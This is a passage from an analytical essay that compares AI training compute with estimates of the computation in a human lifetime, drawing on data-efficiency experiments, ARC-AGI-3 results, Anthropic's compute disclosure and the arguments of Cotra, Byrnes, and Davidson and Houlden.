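Moving from one model to five took ten times the compute and cut the data requirement by a further factor of only 1.8. Both options use far more compute than normal. The best result per FLOP would come from training a model of about 10 million parameters in a single pass over this text, which would take about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The ensemble used about 11,000 times that. Even with unlimited compute, the predicted saving is about fivefold, a small part of a 150,000-fold difference in words. The experiments were small, but the team's extrapolations suggest that the advantage would stay about the same with more text.

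Within months, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a larger data saving, with an ensemble of 18 billion total parameters that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. One pass through the data would take the ensemble about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. If the standard model had the usual one parameter for every 20 tokens, its training would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The tenfold data saving would then take at least 36 times the compute, and several times more if the ensemble made repeated passes.

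Saving data doesn't always require so much extra computation. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra training in mathematics, an ensemble of four that used 4 billion tokens scored 40.4 percent on average across three tests, while a single model that used 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. If each of the four made four passes, the ensemble processed 64 billion tokens in all, slightly fewer than the single model did. Part of this gain came from better training settings that the single model lacked. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, also saved both data and computation. They first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, each following a hidden rule, and it then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

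EfficientZero V2, a system that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, learns to predict how a video game will respond and uses those predictions to try out moves before it makes them. It also goes back over old experience as its predictions improve. Both techniques replace play with computation. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, the system beat the human reference score on 15, but it did very badly at some games that require long exploration before any reward.

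### Learning within a task

A trained language model can also learn from its input without changing its parameters, for example by reading the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool. Developing this ability seems to take a lot of training data. Charpentier and colleagues found that the BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from examples in their input. They cite research in which the internal circuits for doing so appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

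*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this kind of learning designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. The test is a set of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and purposeful behaviour, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge of the world gives little advantage. People can usually finish a game within about 20 minutes.

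The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. If a model uses more actions than the human baseline, its score for that level is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)^2

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a model that needs twice as many actions therefore gets 25 percent of the credit, and one that needs three times as many gets 11 percent. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

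In March 2026, people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapted setup that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with an adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

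These results show that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs, at least when the game is short and turn-based. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same parameters in both setups, so the 30-point difference came from how much of its own earlier thinking it could use. The earlier Astra's results also show that computation can substitute for experience. In the standard setup, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. It also cut the cost of the run from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves.

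The score does not account for the training a model received before its first game. Two models that performed equally well would get the same score even if one was trained with 10^24 FLOP and the other with 10^28. Some of that training may have included similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Developers could likewise generate practice games modelled on the 25 public ones, which would add to the training compute and make the hidden games more familiar.

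### Whether the data gap is real

Some people argue that the data gap mostly disappears once earlier learning is counted. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. But the teenager has already had about 17 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. An untrained network has to learn all of that from driving data.

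Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game. Players finished in under two minutes with ordinary graphics, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised familiar things such as ladders and monsters. Similar changes to a smaller game hardly affected a learning algorithm, because it had started with no such knowledge. The argument is also supported by results on ARC-AGI-3, where models that already know a great deal now learn new games as quickly as people do.

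This is a good objection to comparing a few driving lessons with a network's entire training, but a much weaker one to comparing everything a person has learned from with everything a network has. The child's 100 million words and the adult's billion seconds are counted from birth, so they already include everything the teenager learned before getting into a car. They leave out only inherited knowledge, and the genome can hold at most about 800 megabytes of that.

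Defenders of the argument can reply that a word count ignores the huge stream of sensory input a child receives. If that input explains the gap, adding pictures to a model's text should help. It did not in the 2025 BabyLM results, where the best model trained on text and captioned images scored 55.8 on the language tasks and the best text-only model scored 63.0. This was a poor test, however, because the captions replaced half of the ordinary text and the models used a fixed, ready-made image system. The abilities of people born blind are stronger evidence against the idea that humans learn efficiently because they receive so much sensory data.

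Those who think the gap is real also point out that no known algorithm can spend the equivalent of 17 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive competently in 30 hours on the road, as a teenager can. If one existed, car companies would presumably have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. One possible answer is that a network with enough general knowledge would be too big to run in a car. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. Memory limits may explain part of the difference in driving, but they don't explain why language models, which run in data centres, still need trillions of tokens.

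The compute needed for training depends less on the size of the data gap than on how it is closed. If the brain saves data by using a bigger network and going over its experience many times, engineers who copy it will use more FLOP on each example. The experiments with fixed data mostly fit this pattern. If the brain has a better learning algorithm, copying it might save both data and compute. Counting words can't distinguish these possibilities. The case that training could take less compute rests on the estimate that a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP for everything it does, including any repetition and imagination. A direct test would train a network on a child's full sensory stream up to the equivalent of age 13, using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-BERT was trained on a similar number of words but not the rest of the sensory stream, with about three millionths of that compute.

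## The compute gap between AI training and a human lifetime

The compute gap is the number of OOMs by which an AI's training compute exceeds the human lifetime figure, for an AI about as competent as a person:

compute gap = log10(AI training compute ÷ human lifetime figure)

A training run of 10^28 FLOP uses 10,000 times the central estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. Both figures are uncertain. If no AI of comparable competence exists yet, a forecaster also has to guess how much compute it will take to train one. Forecasts from 2025 put the gap at 4 or 5 orders of magnitude. Most of the models that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2026 would give a gap of 2 or less.

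### Estimates for AI that does not exist yet

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much further software could improve once AI does all the research at an AI company. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. If training this AI takes 10^28 FLOP, its training is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude because they are unsure about both the training run and the brain.

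The estimate also assumes that the finished AI does as much expert work per FLOP as a human brain. This matters because developers can compensate for less training computation by letting a model think for longer on each problem. If an AI took 10^24 FLOP to train but needed a thousand times the brain's computation for every hour of work, few people would say it had matched human efficiency.

Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. These improvements would give more capability from the same training compute, so lowering 10^28 by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude doesn't give the smallest training run that would produce a human-level system.

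The 5-OOM estimate comes from the Forethought note on physical limits, which assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. The note got this number by assuming that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the assumed growth was about 5,000-fold. The note also assumed that each of GPT-6's computations would be as useful as one of the brain's, and warned that this could be wrong in either direction.

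OpenAI has since released a GPT-6. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for training GPT-6 Astra, about a hundredth of what the note assumed. That would reduce the gap from 5 OOMs to 3. The reduction comes entirely from the note's training estimate, which extrapolated a trend in the size of training runs that didn't hold.

A gap of 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. Effective compute includes both larger training runs and better algorithms, but to close the compute gap, developers would have to get the whole factor of 100,000 from better methods and data.

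### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that many took considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high.

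That puts most of the year's Claude models no more than 2 OOMs above the central human figure. A model that took 10^25 FLOP would be 1 OOM above it.

The total includes pretraining and later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. One of these later stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Leaving out the later stages would have made the figure much less informative. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error in predicting text after pretraining, at 0.904 and 0.902. But on Anthropic's index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149.

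The disclosure also covers only "most" released models, which it doesn't name. It excludes internal models, and by November Anthropic had one that scored 186.3 on the same index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to the public. Anthropic's training compute may also not be typical of the industry. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about ten times Anthropic's 10^26.

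Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size and cost of AI models, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks the statement allows this for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models below that line would then include several versions of Opus 4 and possibly Opus 5.0. For a rough calculation, he assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. Those numbers, which are one outsider's guesses, would give gaps of about 2.5 and 3.2 OOMs.

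Anthropic had expected its training runs to grow. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison's blog carried a report that the company did not count Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a 10^26 FLOP model but said future models would be much bigger. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

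The estimates of 4 or 5 OOMs are guesses about the compute needed to train an AI that can replace human researchers, while the figure of 2 OOMs is based on the compute Anthropic used to train models that can't yet do all of that work. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the gap has shrunk. If a model falls short of human competence after 10^26 FLOP, its developer would need more than that to reach it with the same methods, so the gap at comparable competence is larger than 2 OOMs.

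The disclosure makes 10^28 FLOP look like a less safe assumption. If methods keep improving and the first AI able to automate AI research is trained with 10^26 FLOP, then on the central estimate for the brain, human learning would guarantee room for only 2 more orders of magnitude of savings, rather than the 4 Davidson and Houlden expected. Any further savings would require machines to learn more efficiently than people.

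### How the gap depends on the brain estimate

The size of the gap depends as much on the figure used for human lifetime compute as on the training run. The table gives the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) for three sizes of run and three human figures. The human figures are the bottom, middle and top of the range implied by Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's speed.

| AI training run | Human figure 10^22 | Human figure 10^24 | Human figure 10^26 |
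|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The bottom row runs from 2 to 6, the same as Davidson and Houlden's range. Uncertainty about the brain is therefore enough to produce their whole range, even with the training run fixed at 10^28 FLOP. If the run could also take anywhere from 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP, the range would widen to between 1 and 7. A gap of 7 would require the largest run and the smallest human figure, and a gap of 1 would require the opposite combination.

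A gap of zero means that the training run and a human lifetime use equal amounts of computation, and a gap of −1 means that the run uses a tenth as much. If the AI can do everything an educated adult can, a negative gap would refute the claim that nothing can learn with less computation than the brain. If the AI is less capable than that, a negative gap shows only that its developer has not yet used a lifetime's worth of computation to train it.

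Zero and negative gaps don't mean that algorithmic progress has run out, because the human example doesn't rule out training with even less computation.

The right-hand column assumes that the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, a plausible figure at the top of Carlsmith's range. If so, training most of the 2026 Claude models took less computation than a human upbringing, and any shortfall compared with an adult might be due to too little training rather than worse algorithms. In the left-hand column, the same models may have used up to 10,000 times as much computation as a person, and poor algorithms or data would be the more natural explanation. Better measurements of the brain could therefore change this comparison as much as another disclosure from an AI company.

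### What the two totals measure

Even if both compute figures were exact, we would be comparing two very different learners. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the best language models already had more general knowledge than any living person by early 2023. A person who spends thirty years becoming a tax lawyer does not usually also learn organic chemistry, Portuguese and Ottoman history.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has the knowledge of 100 specialists. Each of them spent 20 years on a general upbringing and 12 on a specialty. A single learner would need the upbringing only once, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the human equivalent is

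6 × 10^23 + 100 × 4 × 10^23 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The gap between that total and a training run of 10^26 FLOP is 0.4 OOMs instead of 2. This correction is probably too large, because much of what a model knows is factual detail that people look up when they need it, and memorising the contents of a textbook may take much less computation than becoming good at using them.

People also have abilities that language models lack. A teenager can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An employee gets better at a job for years, while a typical model's parameters stay fixed as it works, so it has to rely on notes that fit in its input. Adding these abilities to a model might require more training compute, which would widen the gap. Alternatively, the comparison could exclude the brain computation that serves abilities the model lacks. If half of the brain's computation goes to moving the body and to senses the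 model doesn't have, excluding it lowers the human figure to 5 × 10^23 FLOP and widens the gap by 0.3 OOMs.

FLOP totals depend partly on the precision of the arithmetic. AI chips can use 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, 8-bit ones. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, so totals for the same chips running for the same time could differ by more than half an OOM. Nobody knows which format would make for a fair comparison with a brain.

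### Running costs and copies

A brain uses the same organ to learn and to work, so Carlsmith's estimate also gives the computation in an hour of human labour:

10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

The computation a language model needs for each token depends on how many parameters it uses for that token. Nesov guesses about 450 billion for Opus 4. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 9 × 10^11 FLOP, so the model could process 4 million tokens with the computation a human brain does in an hour. If the model needs fewer tokens than that to do an hour of an expert's work, it uses less computation than the brain. With Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, the break-even point could be from 40,000 to 400 million tokens.

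Davidson and Houlden avoided this problem by assuming that the AI and the expert do equal amounts of work per FLOP. In real systems, their work per FLOP may differ by several orders of magnitude, and there is no settled way to weigh an advantage in running compute against a disadvantage in training compute. A model that takes a lot of compute to train but little to run may still be the better choice for someone with a lot of work to do.

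Every person has to learn from the beginning, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Davidson and Houlden describe a starting point with 30,000 AI researchers. Divided among that many copies, a training run of 10^28 FLOP comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP each. By this measure, each copy already takes only about a third of the compute of a human lifetime.

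The measure is useful to a company that wants a large workforce, but it doesn't help show how efficient training could become. If a better method could train the same model with 10^24 FLOP, the developer would use 10,000 times less training compute whether it then ran one copy or a million.

### Experiments and teacher models

Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models and check that the full design will work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that this checking now takes as much compute for one big run as training a whole model did 18 months earlier, according to the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 (*18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats compute for experiments and researchers' labour as the two inputs to software progress. The final model's training compute does not include the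 compute used for these experiments and checks.

Developers also use existing models to write text or solve problems for a new model to learn from. Suppose a teacher model that uses 450 billion parameters per token writes 10 trillion tokens. At 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, this takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model with 100 billion parameters would then need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on those tokens. Counting only the student's own training, the gap is 0.8 OOMs. But writing the tokens and training the student would together take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.5 times as much, and that excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

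This may affect some of the models in Anthropic's disclosure. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its training compute could be low because some of what it learned came from an earlier run that used more compute.

The human lifetime figure has similar omissions, so a forecaster who adds the teacher model's compute to the AI's total should add that of human teachers to the child's. Leaving both out is consistent, but the resulting gap covers only the last learner in a long chain. It does not measure how much compute a developer would need to build that learner without earlier models or research.

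### When a larger run falls short

AI developers passed the central estimate of the compute in a human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP, years ago. Training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and the model did not transform the world. This result shows that Google's method and data were not good enough, but it doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is too little, because PaLM's training was a different procedure from a child's learning.

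Training runs that fall short of human-level competence put a lower bound on how inefficient current methods are. If a run of 10^27 FLOP falls short, developers using the same methods and data need more than 10^27 FLOP to reach that level, assuming they can reach it that way at all. Measured against the central human figure, those methods are more than 3 OOMs less efficient than a person. Each larger run that fails raises the minimum inefficiency factor for the methods of its time, and with it the room for improvement that the human example guarantees.

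Weakening the existence proof itself would take evidence about people, such as a much higher estimate of the brain's speed or signs that children depend on some inheritance or experience that engineers can't reproduce. Failed training runs bear more directly on when an efficient method will arrive. If capable researchers keep trying new methods and still need far more computation than a brain, the efficient method is probably hard to find, and forecasters should be more reluctant to predict it soon.

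## Whether a machine could learn with less computation than the brain

Capping algorithmic progress at the human lifetime figure requires assuming that no machine could reach human-level competence with much less than 10^24 FLOP. Human learning can't establish this, so support would have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of engineers competing with biology or evidence that evolution left little to improve.

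Opinions differ by many orders of magnitude. Cotra expected the methods of 2020 to need about a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Byrnes expects machines to need much less than a brain once researchers understand how it learns. Davidson and Houlden think the best possible software could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, though the gain they measure doesn't translate directly into a smaller training run.

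### Why Cotra expected machines to do worse

Cotra multiplied the human lifetime figure by an inefficiency factor, meaning the number of times more compute an engineered learner needs than a brain does. A factor of 1 would make the two equal, and a factor below 1 would mean that the machine does better. She chose a median of about 1,000:

10^24 FLOP × 1,000 = 10^27 FLOP

She called this choice somewhat arbitrary and gave it a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs.

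Some of her reasons came from the AI systems of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra also pointed out that a larger network does more computation on each second of experience and usually needs more seconds of it, so a network ten times too large might take about a hundred times as much compute to train. Finally, babies may inherit useful priors that researchers would have to use compute to rediscover.

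Her remaining reason was historical evidence from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had compared several human inventions with their natural counterparts to see how far engineers lag behind evolution.

| Artefact | Natural counterpart | Measure | Artefact's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 3 OOMs worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 OOMs worse |
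| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency at capturing sunlight | 1 OOM better |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 4 OOMs worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 OOMs worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Energy used to make it | 4 OOMs worse |
| Digital camera sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 OOMs worse |

These are rough estimates. For example, a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages roughly 170 watts. Christiano guessed from the kidneys' share of body mass that they use about half a watt, roughly 340 times less.

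In Cotra's summary, human technology was 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than its biological counterparts in energy use and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. She thought the brain's speed in FLOP/s was more like the energy use of a finished organ, while the total computation over a lifetime of learning was more like the cost of making one. This was a reason to expect AI to be further behind the brain in the computation needed for training than in the computation needed to run a trained system.

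It is hard to see why the efficiency of dialysis machines should predict the efficiency of learning algorithms. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, David Schneider-Joseph wrote that most of the comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet learning algorithms improved enormously over those decades. The chip comparison would have changed, because processors had become about three orders of magnitude more energy-efficient since 2000 by Christiano's estimate, but that improvement came from hardware.

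The factor also made little difference to Cotra's forecast. She gave the lifetime anchor very little weight, and according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only her most plausible anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

Even if 1,000 was the right factor for 2020, it would not support a cap, because it compares the brain with that year's methods rather than with the best method anyone could find. Solar panels already capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, so engineers have overtaken evolution on at least one measure.

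### Whether the factor counts inefficiency twice

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes disputes the factor. He argues that Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already includes any inefficiency in using a computer to do what neurons do, because it is a count of the operations a computer would need to do the brain's work.

He illustrates the mistake with energy. Suppose that a chip performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP for each joule of energy. Matching the brain would then take

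10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule) = 200,000 watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the machine, at 200 kilowatts, would be 4 OOMs less energy-efficient. The 200 kilowatts already reflect how inefficient the chips are, so it would make no sense to add another 3 OOMs, bringing the total to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that artefacts are usually a thousand times worse than organs.

Byrnes later added that his figure for chips might be wrong. Forethought puts chips in 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which would reduce the power requirement to 100 watts, five times what a brain uses. A penalty of three orders of magnitude for inferior hardware would then be much too large, as well as a double count.

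He also objects to Cotra's use of separate penalties for speed and for lifetime learning. If a machine runs a brain-like algorithm and learns equally well from the same amount of experience, its lifetime computation and the brain's cover the same number of seconds. A machine that needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s then needs exactly ten times the brain's lifetime FLOP.

This is a convincing reply to the argument from dialysis machines, but it is weaker against the evidence from GPT-3 and AlphaStar, because Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has the right software. The estimate makes no allowance for an algorithm that learns less from each example than a brain does. Byrnes answers this part of Cotra's case by supposing that human intelligence depends on a learning method fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, that people can understand it, and that they will eventually find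 it. Such a method would presumably need about as much experience as a brain does. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, and that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected them.

Cotra and Byrnes are therefore estimating different things. Cotra's factor applies to a developer who starts with the methods of 2020, while Byrnes's applies to one who has already discovered how the brain learns. Only Byrnes's factor is relevant to how efficient training could ultimately become.

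### Running an algorithm without simulating neurons

Byrnes goes further and guesses that the inefficiency factor for a brain-like algorithm would be far below 1, at least after engineers had spent a few years improving their crude first versions. A computer that ran the learning algorithm by simulating neurons would have a factor of 1 by definition, and one that ran the algorithm directly should need much less computation.

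He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can do it in nanoseconds, or it can take vastly longer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator and letting the simulated calculator do the multiplication. His example from biology is the central pattern generator, a circuit of neurons that produces a repeating rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around in a loop. A programmer who understood its purpose could replace all of them with a single line of code:

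y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point.

Computers can take shortcuts like this partly because chips are, by his estimate, about 7 orders of magnitude faster than neurons. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones in turn, but many slow processors can't match a fast one when each step depends on the last. Evolution therefore had fewer ways to implement an algorithm than engineers do.

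There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain than the calculator suggests. First, Carlsmith's central estimate already leaves out much of the waste, because it allows only 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse, and simulating the cell's chemistry would take many more. Second, a rhythm is unusually easy to summarise. What an adult knows about contract law may have no description much shorter than the connections that store it, in which case a machine would have to do something like the brain's work to learn it. Nobody knows how much of the brain's computation can be summarised as easily as the rhythm.

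### Seven possible gains over human learning

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways software could improve on human learning. The first three concern the data a person learns from, and the rest concern how brains learn and work together.

| Source of gain | Estimated factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for each connection | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
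| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 to 9 × 10^13 | about 4 to 14 |

The largest item rests on the idea that the brain has far more synapses than it can put to good use with the amount of experience a person gets. This item depends on a formula for language models, which is worked through in the next part of this section.

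A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, and often studies something else, such as history or poetry. A machine could study its specialty around the clock, which gives the estimated factor of 3 for relevant data. Byrnes similarly notes that the smartest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a 15-year-old's brain has done about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so even some humans become highly skilled with half the lifetime figure.

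Better data would include clearer explanations. People learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has organised the material carefully, and AI systems could prepare lessons of that quality on every subject. They could also demonstrate how to do work at a higher standard than any human can.

The brain's algorithm has to work within physical constraints. Signals travel slowly between distant regions. A synapse changes according to what happens near it, while the standard method for training neural networks calculates how each parameter contributed to an error. Brains also can't reuse one set of connection strengths in many places the way convolutional networks do. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that computers have constraints too, such as how fast they can fetch data from memory, and that evolution could shape the brain's hardware and software together.

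For human variation, they imagine combining the best mutations found in different people, perhaps raising intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They roughly estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning has the same effect as gaining 30 points, so a gain of 100 points would equal 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation.

They expect a better learning algorithm to be possible because evolution searches blindly and leaves obvious flaws in place. A nerve in the giraffe's neck, for example, runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. The brain's algorithm also has to fit in the genome, while an AI could write a far longer one and build knowledge into it. In a fair comparison with a child, though, the machine could have built-in knowledge only if everything it started with fitted in the genome's 800 megabytes.

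The final item is coordination within groups. People have to put their thoughts into words to share them, but copies of an AI could exchange their internal states directly. This might make a team of copies far more capable without reducing the compute needed to train any of them.

Multiplying the seven factors assumes that no gain reduces another, but some of them probably overlap. For example, cutting out irrelevant lessons is one way to improve data quality, and a brain that combined the best human mutations would already have a better learning algorithm. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end from 14 OOMs to 10 because of this risk of double counting and because 14 feels extremely high to them.

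The reduction is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson first summed the upper estimates to 12 OOMs and reduced the total to 10. When a reader pointed out that they sum to 14, he corrected the sum but kept the 10, so the reduction grew from 2 OOMs to 4. Another reader asked why he put the gain from a better learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that this item stood for all other possible improvements and was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people how much each source might contribute, then had others review the results. He conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty.

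The numbers are therefore informed guesses, and neither end of the range deserves much trust. But a single one of these improvements would refute a cap at the brain's level, even if it saved less than 4 OOMs, provided that it lowers the compute needed to reach human-level competence.

### Does the brain have too little data?

The estimate of up to 5 OOMs for the largest item comes from research on language models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They named their best-known model Chinchilla. They found that a simple formula fitted the results:

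L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

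To apply the formula to a brain, Davidson and Houlden count each of its 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each of the 10^9 seconds in thirty-odd years as one data point. The extra losses are then

406.4 ÷ (10^14)^0.34 ≈ 0.007 from limited size

410.7 ÷ (10^9)^0.28 ≈ 1.240 from limited data

The total loss is about 2.94. Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data, so most of the synapses contribute almost nothing. Under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training this network would take 6 × 10^14 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the human lifetime figure.

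A smaller network with more data could reach the same loss for much less. The avoidable loss has to stay at about 1.247, but a developer can choose how to divide it between the two terms. Compute is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term, which here means 0.563 from limited size and 0.684 from limited data. Solving for N and D gives

N ≈ 3 × 10^8 parameters

D ≈ 8 × 10^9 tokens

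6 × N × D ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The saving is a factor of about 46,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher who wrote code to do the calculation for Forethought, got 4.5.

Taken literally, this result means a language model with 300 million parameters would match an adult human. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had over a billion parameters and could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. GPT-BERT, the winning model from the BabyLM competition, used about a tenth of the compute in this calculation and fell well short of a child's understanding. Nobody would expect a model trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-BERT, which is still very little, to replace a lawyer or an engineer.

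The first step is mistaken because the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for language models don't describe the brain. The formula predicts that an enormous text model trained on only a billion tokens would be poor at predicting text, no better than a small model with more data, and that may well be true. But a person who has lived for a billion seconds isn't incompetent, so a brain must learn much more from each second than a language model learns from each token.

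Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary. At LeCun's rate for vision, a 32-year-old would have received about 8 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or 80 per synapse. The usual rule of thumb, from Chinchilla, is 20 tokens per parameter. If a byte of vision counted as a token, the brain would have more data than the rule calls for, and the supposed saving would disappear.

A weaker version of the argument avoids these problems. It assumes that brain-like learning follows a formula of the same shape, with the same exponents but unknown values for A and B. The possible saving then depends on how much of the brain's avoidable error comes from having too few synapses and how much from having too little experience.

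| Share of avoidable error due to limited size | Compute saved by the best balance |
|---|---|
| 0.6% (using the Chinchilla constants) | 4.7 OOMs |
| 10% | 1.2 OOMs |
| 45% | none |

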